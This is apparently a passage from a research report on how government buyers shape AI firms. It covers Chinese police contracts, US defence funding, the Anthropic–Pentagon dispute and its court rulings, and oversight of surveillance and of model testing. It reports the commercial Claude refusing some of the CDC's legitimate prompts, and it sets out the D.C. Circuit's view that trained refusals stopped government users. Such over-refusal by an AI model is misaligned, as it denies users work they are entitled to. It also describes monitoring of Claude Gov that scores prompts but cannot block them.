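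If both halves of the argument are right, the Chinese government's wish for control and the AI industry's growth reinforce each other. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI or its AI industry mainly to repression, and they describe most of the new products as small inventions. But Chinese firms held the top four places for accuracy in the US government's face recognition tests at the time, which suggests that at least some of the industry's work was at the leading edge.

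### Defence budgets and private research

Studies of American and allied defence research focus more on funding than on data. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) examines whether government research funding increases or replaces private research spending, using data on industries in the OECD's mostly rich member countries and on French firms.

Governments may favour industries that are already expanding, or prop up ones in decline, so a simple comparison of industries would mislead. Moretti and colleagues therefore used predicted changes in defence research spending. A war or a change of government can raise a country's defence budget for reasons unrelated to the commercial prospects of its aircraft or electronics makers. If private research then grows more in those industries than in others, the extra public money is a likely cause.

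*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) cites this work among studies of how defence research crowds in private research. Crowding in makes it harder to argue that military money merely pays for what firms would have done anyway, since private spending should then stay the same or fall. But the amount firms spend on research doesn't show what they are researching. An electronics company could respond to a radar contract by spending more of its own money on radar, or on the televisions it already planned to make.

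### Open and narrow calls

Howell and colleagues studied the effects of how precisely an agency specifies what it wants. The US Air Force gives small companies research awards through the Small Business Innovation Research programme. Its conventional calls name a narrow problem, such as "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In 2018 it added open calls, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

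Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and proposals that scored above a cutoff won an award. The budget determined the cutoff, so a company just above it should be much like one just below it, apart from having the award. The researchers compared winners with losers in this way among 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before. They followed the companies until early 2023.

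| Outcome | Open award | Conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Later military contract outside the programme | +11.4 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Venture capital investment | +12 points | No positive effect |
| At least one patent | +8.9 points | No positive effect |
| Highly original patent | +7 points | No positive effect |
| More awards from the same programme | No effect | More likely |

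The open awards did better although they paid only about $50,000 for three months' work, compared with $150,000 for nine months under the conventional awards. Conventional awards mostly helped companies win more awards of the same kind. The Air Force had worried about this because some companies seemed to live on research awards without ever selling a product.

Open calls attracted more young companies from places like Silicon Valley, which might have done well under any system. But the results do not depend on the youngest or smallest companies, and open awards also helped companies that had earlier applied to conventional calls. Awards under the less specific conventional calls did increase patenting. The wording of the call itself therefore seems to matter. Of the researchers, Rathje works for the Air Force and Howell was an unpaid adviser to the Defense Department. However, the cutoff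 leaves less room for judgement than most methods.

The conventional awards are a discouraging example for agencies that want to steer research. The Air Force told companies precisely what to work on, but the awards had no measurable effect on whether the military later bought anything from them. The companies presumably changed the direction of their research for the nine months they were paid to, but the change led to little afterward.

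In open calls, by contrast, companies often adapt for the military something they are already developing for private customers. Anduril, a maker of military hardware and software, received its first government contract through an open call in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in contracts from the armed forces by 2023. It was already building military technology when it applied, so the award is better evidence that an open call can bring a company into the defence market than that it can change what the company makes. Howell and colleagues studied awards covering many technologies and did not estimate a separate effect for AI.

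### More products or different ones

Most of these studies count products, patents, investments or dollars, which do not show directly whether a contract changed what a firm worked on.

In the Chinese data, police contracts seem to have shifted firms slightly towards government work while greatly increasing their output of both government and commercial software. Before their first police contract, firms that went on to get data-scarce contracts had released an average of 8.8 commercial products and 6.3 government ones, a government share of 42 per cent. By Beraja and colleagues' estimates, 49 per cent of the products these firms added over the next three years were for government. For firms with data-rich contracts, the share rose from 50 to 53 per cent. This rough comparison leaves out general-purpose products and attributes all growth after the contract to the contract itself, so the shift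 could easily be smaller or larger.

Commercial software can also be surveillance software. The study's examples of commercial products include a visual recognition system for shops. If police video makes it cheaper to build a program that recognises shoppers, the contract has extended surveillance to a new customer, even though the program appears in the statistics as a commercial spillover.

Procurement's more important effect on the direction of research may have come before a firm's first contract. For example, someone who might have worked on medical scans may instead found a face recognition company because the police are buying. Comparing the same firm before and after it wins a contract does not capture that decision, and every firm in the sample was already in face recognition. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether growth in face recognition came at the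 expense of other kinds of AI. The Chinese studies may therefore greatly understate how far police demand steered the field. They could also overstate the value of that demand if talented engineers would otherwise have done something more useful.

The best statistical evidence on the direction of innovation comes from artificial limbs. In *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation*, Clemens and Rogers (2020) studied American patents around the Civil War and the First World War, when the government suddenly needed prosthetics for large numbers of wounded soldiers. Prosthetics patents rose in both wars compared with patents in other medical and mechanical fields. Clemens and Rogers also analysed the patents' text to see what inventors were trying to improve. Inventors concentrated on making limbs more cheaply and efficiently during the Civil War, but not during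 the First World War. They also emphasised different qualities in each war, such as comfort or appearance, in line with what the buyers wanted.

The terms of purchase help explain the difference. In *Procurement regimes and medical innovation*, Clemens and Rogers argue that a fixed price encourages inventors to cut costs, especially if the price is too low for them to make a profit otherwise. The government influenced which problems inventors thought worth solving by setting the price and choosing among the products on offer, without having to tell anyone how to build a leg.

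Beraja and colleagues cite the prosthetics study as an example of firms specialising after a surge in government demand, and contrast it with their own finding that Chinese firms also made more products for other customers. The two results are compatible, because a program trained on millions of faces has many more other uses than a better way to carve a wooden leg. Government demand probably narrows a firm's work less when the firm can use more of what it learns elsewhere.

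### Would frontier AI companies gain in the same way?

The Chinese result depends on firms getting government data they could not get elsewhere and being able to reuse that data, or the programs trained on it, in other products. Street video met the first condition in China, and firms' behaviour suggests it also met the second.

American intelligence data often fails the second condition. Training on intercepted calls improved BBN's speech recogniser, but a company can't freely use a program trained on secret recordings in a commercial product. When agencies did share data, they often gave it to the whole field, as DARPA did with recorded telephone conversations. Shared data can steer research at least as much as a private supply, but comparing firms with and without contracts would miss the effect, because both groups have the data.

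Frontier AI companies also need government data less. They train general-purpose models on huge amounts of public text, images and code, and learn from their own customers. In the model of Beraja and colleagues, government data adds little to commercial output if private data is a good enough substitute. It could still matter in fields where governments hold most of the records. The researchers name health and satellite data, and mention a contract between Britain's National Health Service and Amazon as a possible case. A company with access to millions of patient records might well build medical products that its rivals could not.

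The money and reputation that come with an award probably matter less to these companies too. A $50,000 award can help an unknown start-up convince investors that the military is interested in its product, but a company that has already raised billions of dollars does not need that help.

The figure of two extra products in three years therefore can't be assumed to hold for the companies that now sell frontier models to US agencies. It is based on contracts from 2019 or earlier in a single industry, in a country where the state owned much of the relevant data and also subsidised AI in other ways. The prosthetics study involves a much older technology, but its central finding may apply more widely, because buyers can influence a design without supplying data if they are important enough that companies want to meet their requirements.

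## Contracts and court records: security agencies as customers of frontier AI companies

The CIA has been investing in commercial technology since 1999, when it set up In-Q-Tel, a non-profit fund that takes small stakes in start-ups. In-Q-Tel usually also pays them to adapt their products for intelligence work, and relies on private investors to cover most of the development costs.

### From In-Q-Tel to Palantir

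In-Q-Tel's best-known investment is Palantir, a software company founded in 2003. Its founders wanted to find terrorists using methods that PayPal had developed to fight fraud. In-Q-Tel invested about $2 million, much less than co-founder Peter Thiel did, and the CIA was Palantir's only customer for roughly three years. Palantir's engineers showed each version of the software to intelligence analysts and revised it based on their feedback. The software joins separate databases and lets an analyst follow links between people, places and events, which is what the national laboratories had tried to do with ADVISE.

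The CIA clearly influenced Palantir's product, and access to its analysts probably mattered more than its money. There is much less reason to think the CIA changed AI research. Link analysis was an established technique, and Palantir's main achievement was making it usable on an agency's own messy records.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also became a customer, giving Palantir a $41 million contract in 2014 for a system to manage investigations. In April 2025 it added about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, which was to help officials choose whom to deport, track people who leave voluntarily and follow each case to its end. ICE was buying a way to combine records it could already obtain. Governments supplied more than half of Palantir's $2.9 billion revenue in 2024, so the company has a strong incentive to build what agencies like ICE ask for.

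### Contracts worth up to $200 million

Frontier AI companies depend far less on government. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic's agreement was to run for two years.

These agreements formally paid for research. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes Anthropic's as an "other transaction" to develop prototype AI capabilities, and the Pentagon took the first payment to OpenAI, about $2 million, from its research and development budget. But Anthropic's task was to integrate AI across the department, which makes its agreement close to an ordinary purchase of software and support.

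The table treats the full $200 million as if the Pentagon had spent it in a single year, and compares it with figures from company announcements and press reports.

| Company | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Annual revenue at the rate of February 2026, $14 billion | 1.4% |
| OpenAI | Revenue in 2025, about $13 billion | 1.5% |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | Research and development in 2024, $49 billion | 0.4% |
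| xAI | Revenue it expected for 2025, about $500 million | 40% |

These percentages are upper limits because the Pentagon could spend much less than the $200 million ceiling. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered their models to the government for $1, so civilian agencies paid almost nothing. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, about as much as the federal government spent on AI research in 2022.

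The contracts were therefore too small to redirect a company's research by themselves, except perhaps at xAI. The Pentagon would become a larger customer if Congress approved its $4.2 billion request for AI infrastructure, although much of that money could go to suppliers of chips and data centres.

### The dispute over two uses

Intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the terms went to court, so the public record is unusually detailed. The fullest account is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

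Anthropic gave Pentagon users more freedom than its commercial customers. By January 2026, the Pentagon could use Claude for foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon's security agency nevertheless gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and nobody in the department had recorded a supply chain concern about the company before March 2026.

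In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services.

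Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do, an objection that could disappear as the technology improved. The objection to mass surveillance was also partly about reliability, since Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. But it was mainly about the law, because Anthropic believed that AI changed what surveillance could do "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

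The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call for permission if it needed an exception. A commander could hardly work that way in the middle of an operation. Hegseth later wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", should decide the fate of the armed forces. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but have no say in a company's usage policy.

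In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. The disagreement was therefore fairly narrow. Anthropic thought it could refuse to sell Claude for two purposes and lose the contract if the Pentagon objected, while the Pentagon thought such a refusal made the company unsafe to have anywhere in its supply chain.

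The dispute worsened after the military raid on 3 January that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive reportedly questioned Palantir about Claude's part in it, and Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. According to Lin, the record did not show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's competence, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the raid.

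At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, though he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. Anthropic refused, even though the department had threatened to label it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

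### What "all lawful uses" would allow

The Pentagon said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that it had no interest in it. Anthropic's restriction could still have limited the department, because agencies can lawfully gather a great deal about Americans without a warrant, and they don't generally call this mass surveillance.

Security agencies can buy some personal data from brokers, who sell records of people's locations, browsing and purchases collected by phone apps and advertising companies. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think this applied to data it bought on the open market. The NSA, also part of the Pentagon, has acknowledged buying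 records of Americans' internet use. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate did not vote on it.

Foreign-intelligence collection is another source. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. If an American writes to one of those foreigners, the agencies collect that message too. Analysts can search the collected messages for an American's name or e-mail address. The FBI made about 57,000 such searches in the year to November 2023. When Congress renewed the law in April 2024, it tightened the FBI's internal approvals, but an amendment to require a warrant for most of these searches failed in the House on a tied vote.

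Agencies had these powers before they had language models, but the number of people available to read the material limited their use in practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst needs one hour to combine a person's purchased locations, browsing and contacts into a profile. Profiling a million people would take a million hours, or a year's work for 500 analysts. If a model could do each profile for 10 cents, the same job would cost $100,000. The agency could then afford a search that had been too expensive to attempt, possibly using only records it could lawfully hold.

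Anthropic's objection is therefore stronger than the Pentagon acknowledged in its reply, but that does not make a company the right body to fix the problem. Congress could require warrants for purchased data, a rule that would bind every agency and supplier, whereas Anthropic's contract bound only the users of Claude. The Pentagon could reasonably say that Congress considered tighter rules in 2024 and did not enact them.

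### The supply chain label

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal paperwork, based on a four-page memorandum by Michael, followed in early March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

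The threat to Anthropic was much larger than the loss of its $200 million Pentagon contract. The company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because defence contractors and other customers might drop Claude. The government did not dispute this estimate in court. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner had already switched to another company's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. The Pentagon had far more influence over a company of this size through its power to frighten other customers than through the contract itself.

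The department used Section 3252 of the defence code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Congress assigned challenges under the 2018 act to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

The two courts soon ruled differently. On 26 March, Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 label. The administration then removed its labels and allowed government staff and contractors to keep using Claude, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026). But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label imposed under the 2018 act. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology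 during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

### Lin's ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The First Amendment claim required Anthropic to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

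The best evidence of motive is what the officials themselves said. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had increased because Anthropic was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth accused the company of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement. The same usage restrictions had caused no alarm for two years, and the punishment came the day after Amodei publicly criticised the department.

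The government's technical case had also weakened. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied with detailed statements that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

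Other government actions did not fit the claim that Anthropic might commit sabotage. Hegseth had considered using a law that would have treated the company as essential to national defence. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the NSA had reportedly begun to use it.

Lin also found that the government had given Anthropic no proper chance to respond before punishing it, and that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar contractors from dealing with the company. But the ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. It also leaves open whether a company's limits on how its technology is used are themselves protected speech, as Guariglia (2026) noted in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, written for EFF, which had supported Anthropic in court.

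### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Katsas's central argument was about how Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Those refusals had more than once stopped government users from doing what they wanted. A model already installed may stay the same, but the military will need newer ones because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and each new version lets Anthropic decide again what Claude will refuse. On this reading of the law, the company's motives are irrelevant because the definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why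 Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Katsas had a point that Lin's ruling does not fully answer. Testing can show how a model responds to the prompts that testers try, but nobody can try every prompt that might arise in a war. But this problem applies to every supplier, since OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some requests and replace them with new versions. Anthropic differed in that it had stated its limits openly and would not give them up.

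Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The act lists manipulation alongside sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, so Henderson thought Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive acts, not an "honest and upfront" restriction in a contract. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words described different threats.

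### How both rulings can stand

The courts were ruling on different labels under different laws.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, malicious additions or other subversion | Also "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
| Who hears the challenge | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
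| Result | Label unlawful | Label lawful, 2–1 |

The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. A supplier that openly refuses a use may not be an adversary planning sabotage, but its choices could still prevent the product from working as the customer wants.

The two courts disagreed about the government's motive, and the wording of the laws does not explain why. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the company's advocacy was protected speech, but found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. But the government told Lin that its fear of a secretly altered model would remain "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, Anthropic could not have removed the risk simply by signing, which counts against the D.C. Circuit's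 finding. The two courts did not have identical evidence, though. In the D.C. Circuit case, the department had sent Anthropic a further notice, received its reply and refused in June to reconsider.

Lin's ruling removed the wider punishment, including the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic and the orders agencies had used to carry out the president's instruction. The D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own supply chain.

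Neither result is final. The government appealed Lin's March order, and that appeal was on hold while the D.C. Circuit decided its case. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all of the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

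### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified use on the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and published some of the terms. After criticism, it added in early March that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons. This restriction also covers tracking people with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI said that NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement before using its services.

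This promise goes further than existing law on purchased data. It is weaker where it depends on intention, because an analyst who searches foreign-intelligence files and finds an American's messages could say that the surveillance was directed at a foreigner. The government might also argue for a narrow reading because the clause begins by referring to existing law. OpenAI said it would keep its own safety systems running and involve staff with security clearances. Amodei dismissed such protections as "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that became public, though he was angry with a competitor at the time. Outsiders cannot judge the dispute without seeing the whole contract and how the Pentagon applies it.

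xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February 2026, before Anthropic's deadline. It has not published comparable limits on domestic surveillance.

In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. That December, the Pentagon launched its GenAI.mil platform with Google's Gemini as the first model. In April 2026 Google reportedly agreed to classified use of its AI for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported terms, the AI should not be used for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operations.

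Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In Lin's court, 38 people working on AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms before Anthropic was punished, and OpenAI had already been negotiating, so the punishment alone does not explain why Anthropic's competitors accepted those terms. The case could still influence what they ask for next time. Henderson warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic must agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

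### What changed in the models

The clearest example of security agencies influencing technical work is Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025. When Anthropic announced the models that June, it said they refused less often when handling classified material, understood intelligence documents better and were better at languages important to national security. Anthropic would have had little reason to make that combination of changes for commercial customers, so demand from security agencies did shape its technical work, to a modest extent.

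In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. A question about a dangerous pathogen may be alarming from a stranger but routine from a public health laboratory. Changing a model's refusals for such a customer requires some training or testing, but not a new research programme.

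Anthropic also changed the monitoring for Claude Gov. Its commercial safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited safeguard that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

That secrecy also limits what the company can learn. Chinese face recognition firms probably benefited from police video that they could reuse in other products, but Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and the installed model is not trained on them. A classified deployment may bring money, prestige and general comments from users, but it does not supply data for training the next commercial model.

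The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was mostly about terms of use rather than research. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the two disputed restrictions were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. If the company had accepted the Pentagon's terms on 27 February, Claude Gov would have kept running unchanged under a different contract.

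Autonomous weapons could have been an exception. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make these weapons more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. If so, the Pentagon passed up an obvious opportunity to steer research and asked only for permission to use existing technology.

Public evidence suggests that Mythos is another case of agencies wanting a powerful general model after a company had built it. Anthropic gave government partners access to the model for defensive cybersecurity, free of charge to national security customers. By contrast, IARPA chose the problem of long-range face recognition and paid researchers to work on it.

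These records have a serious gap, because they do not show how many researchers worked on Claude Gov, how much computing power it used or what Anthropic would otherwise have done with them. Other companies may also have secret contracts for work that no court has described.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling could affect research more than the contracts did. It treats a company's training choices as a possible supply chain risk, which gives any developer that wants military customers a reason to train fewer refusals into its models. A developer could leave its main model unchanged and make a separate one for the government, as Anthropic had already done. That would keep the effect on general research small, but Anthropic was labeled a supply chain risk despite having a separate model.

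## The oversight record: who checks the agencies and who tests the models

Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in court because it knew what the department had done and could pay for lawyers. A person whose records come up in a data-mining search usually never finds out, so committees, boards and inspectors have to check such searches. More recently, federal agencies have begun to test AI models before companies release them.

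Independent oversight, as the term is used here, means checking by a body that the checked agency or company cannot fund, staff, silence or overrule. Five questions help to test for it:

- Who pays for the body?
- Who appoints its members, and who can dismiss them?
- What may it see?
- What may it publish?
- What can it stop?

The table applies them to a committee that reviewed Total Information Awareness (TIA), a board that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, and the two agencies most involved in testing frontier AI models.

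| Body | Who pays | Who appoints and dismisses | What it may see | What it may publish | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee, 2003–2004 | Defense Department | Defense secretary | Briefings and testimony | One report, released two months after delivery | Nothing |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Congress | President, with Senate consent to appointments | Classified programmes | Reports without classified details | Nothing |
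| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Models that companies agree to share | Reportedly told in 2026 to stop publishing | Nothing |
| National Security Agency (NSA), as a tester | Defense Department | President | Classified tests, and models that companies agree to share | Results are classified; developers may learn them | Formally nothing; reportedly some releases |

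The two testing agencies are independent of the AI companies, which cannot fund them or dismiss their staff, but not of the government, which buys and uses the models they test.

### The committee on Total Information Awareness

Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld chartered the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee in February 2003, the month Congress first threatened TIA's funding. The committee was to advise him on protecting privacy while the department looked for technology to identify terrorists, according to the Department of Defense's *Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee Statement Received* (2004).

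Newton Minow, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, chaired the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee. The other members named in its report, *Safeguarding Privacy in the Fight Against Terrorism* (2004), include Floyd Abrams, a lawyer known for defending press freedom, and Griffin Bell, a former attorney general. Rumsfeld had appointed them, but people of this standing had little to fear from the Pentagon, which partly made up for that.

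The committee heard more than 60 witnesses from government, industry, universities and advocacy groups, and sent Rumsfeld its report in March 2004, according to KDnuggets (2004). The Pentagon released it at the end of May. By then Congress had closed TIA, and parts of it had moved to NSA's research office under new names.

The report's 12 recommendations would have regulated data mining without ending it. The committee called data mining "a vital tool in the fight against terrorism", as quoted in ASIS International's *Digging Deeper into Data Mining* (2004). But the committee wanted an agency head to authorise it in writing, and advised the Pentagon to ask Congress and the president for a wider framework of law, technology, training and oversight. Nextgov/FCW's *Group issues privacy tips* (2004) reports three more recommendations: minimum technical requirements for acquiring and using data,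 a senior privacy officer in the Defense Department, and research on better tools for protecting privacy.

Written authorisation would have created a record and made a named official responsible, but that official would have been approving searches by their own agency, so the check would not have been independent.

Some people also opposed the recommendations as too strict. The commentator Heather Mac Donald attacked them in the Washington Post, and Abrams (2004), in *Fighting Terrorism While Guarding Privacy*, replied that her attack did not do justice to the subject or to the committee's conclusions.

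It is unclear how many of the recommendations the Pentagon adopted. Rumsfeld said the report made "a substantial contribution", but his statement did not commit the department to any action. TIA's privacy research had already ended. From 2005, the Department of Homeland Security ran ADVISE, its data-mining system, on real people's records without the privacy assessments that the law already required, and no government-wide framework prevented it from doing so.

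### The board that lost its quorum

The 9/11 Commission issued privacy recommendations in July 2004, as the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* recounts. It wanted a board inside the executive branch to watch over civil liberties as the government's powers grew. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board began as a White House advisory body, and Congress made it an independent agency in 2007, according to PolicyRisk's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

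The board can examine secret programmes and advise the president and Congress, but it cannot give agencies orders. In 2014 it found that NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records was illegal. Congress ended the programme the following year, after Edward Snowden's leaks and a court ruling had also turned opinion against it. The finding shows that a body without the power to stop a programme can still have influence if it can examine the programme and publish its conclusions.

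Secrecy limits what the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can tell the public. For example, David Medine, then its chairman, would not discuss searches of Americans' recorded speech.

Early in 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, leaving only one member in office (Hendrix, *Watching the Watchers*, 2025). The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, arguing in their *Complaint* (2025) that nobody could give Congress candid advice about the executive branch if they might lose their job for criticising it.

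That May, Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal. He wrote that unrestricted power to dismiss members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

Six weeks later, in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three D.C. Circuit judges suspended his ruling. The law that governs the board does not explicitly limit the president's power to remove its members. The judges explained that courts have sometimes inferred such a limit, but only for bodies that decide cases. The privacy board only analyses and advises, and its lack of power over the agencies was one reason its members had no protection from removal by the president.

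The appeals court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may dismiss such commissioners at will, overruling a 1935 precedent that had protected them.

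LeBlanc and Felten can still argue that their case is different because the privacy board does not write binding rules for companies or sue them, as the trade commission does in exercising what the court called executive power. But even if the judges accept that Congress may protect the board's members from removal, LeBlanc and Felten would also have to persuade them that Congress did so in a law that does not mention removal. The case was apparently still undecided in November 2026, when James (2026) warned in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that it could affect other agencies too.

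The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several other ways Congress can limit a president's influence. One is to require a quorum, so that an agency cannot act until the Senate has confirmed enough members. That may restrain a president who wants a regulator to act, but when a watchdog such as the privacy board loses its quorum, the agencies it oversees face less scrutiny.

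In April 2026, when Beth Williams was the only member of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the board's staff issued its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). Section 702 is the law on collecting foreigners' messages from American companies. The staff largely praised its value a few weeks before it was due to lapse, and civil liberties groups questioned the report's validity, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

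In 2023 a majority of the full board recommended requiring court approval to search these messages for Americans' names, and Williams dissented. The staff's praise in 2026 may be deserved, but the board had only one member by then, so no one could dissent. The report did not settle the matter in Congress. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, although existing orders remained in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*.

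### Voluntary tests for frontier models

Oversight of the models themselves is newer. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which covers models that could be dangerous in the hands of hackers. The procedure, set out in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works like this:

1. NSA and other agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of a model's abilities in cyber operations.
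2. NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing would qualify.
4. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

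The order prohibits using any of this to create a licensing or approval requirement, so on paper no agency can use it to block a release.

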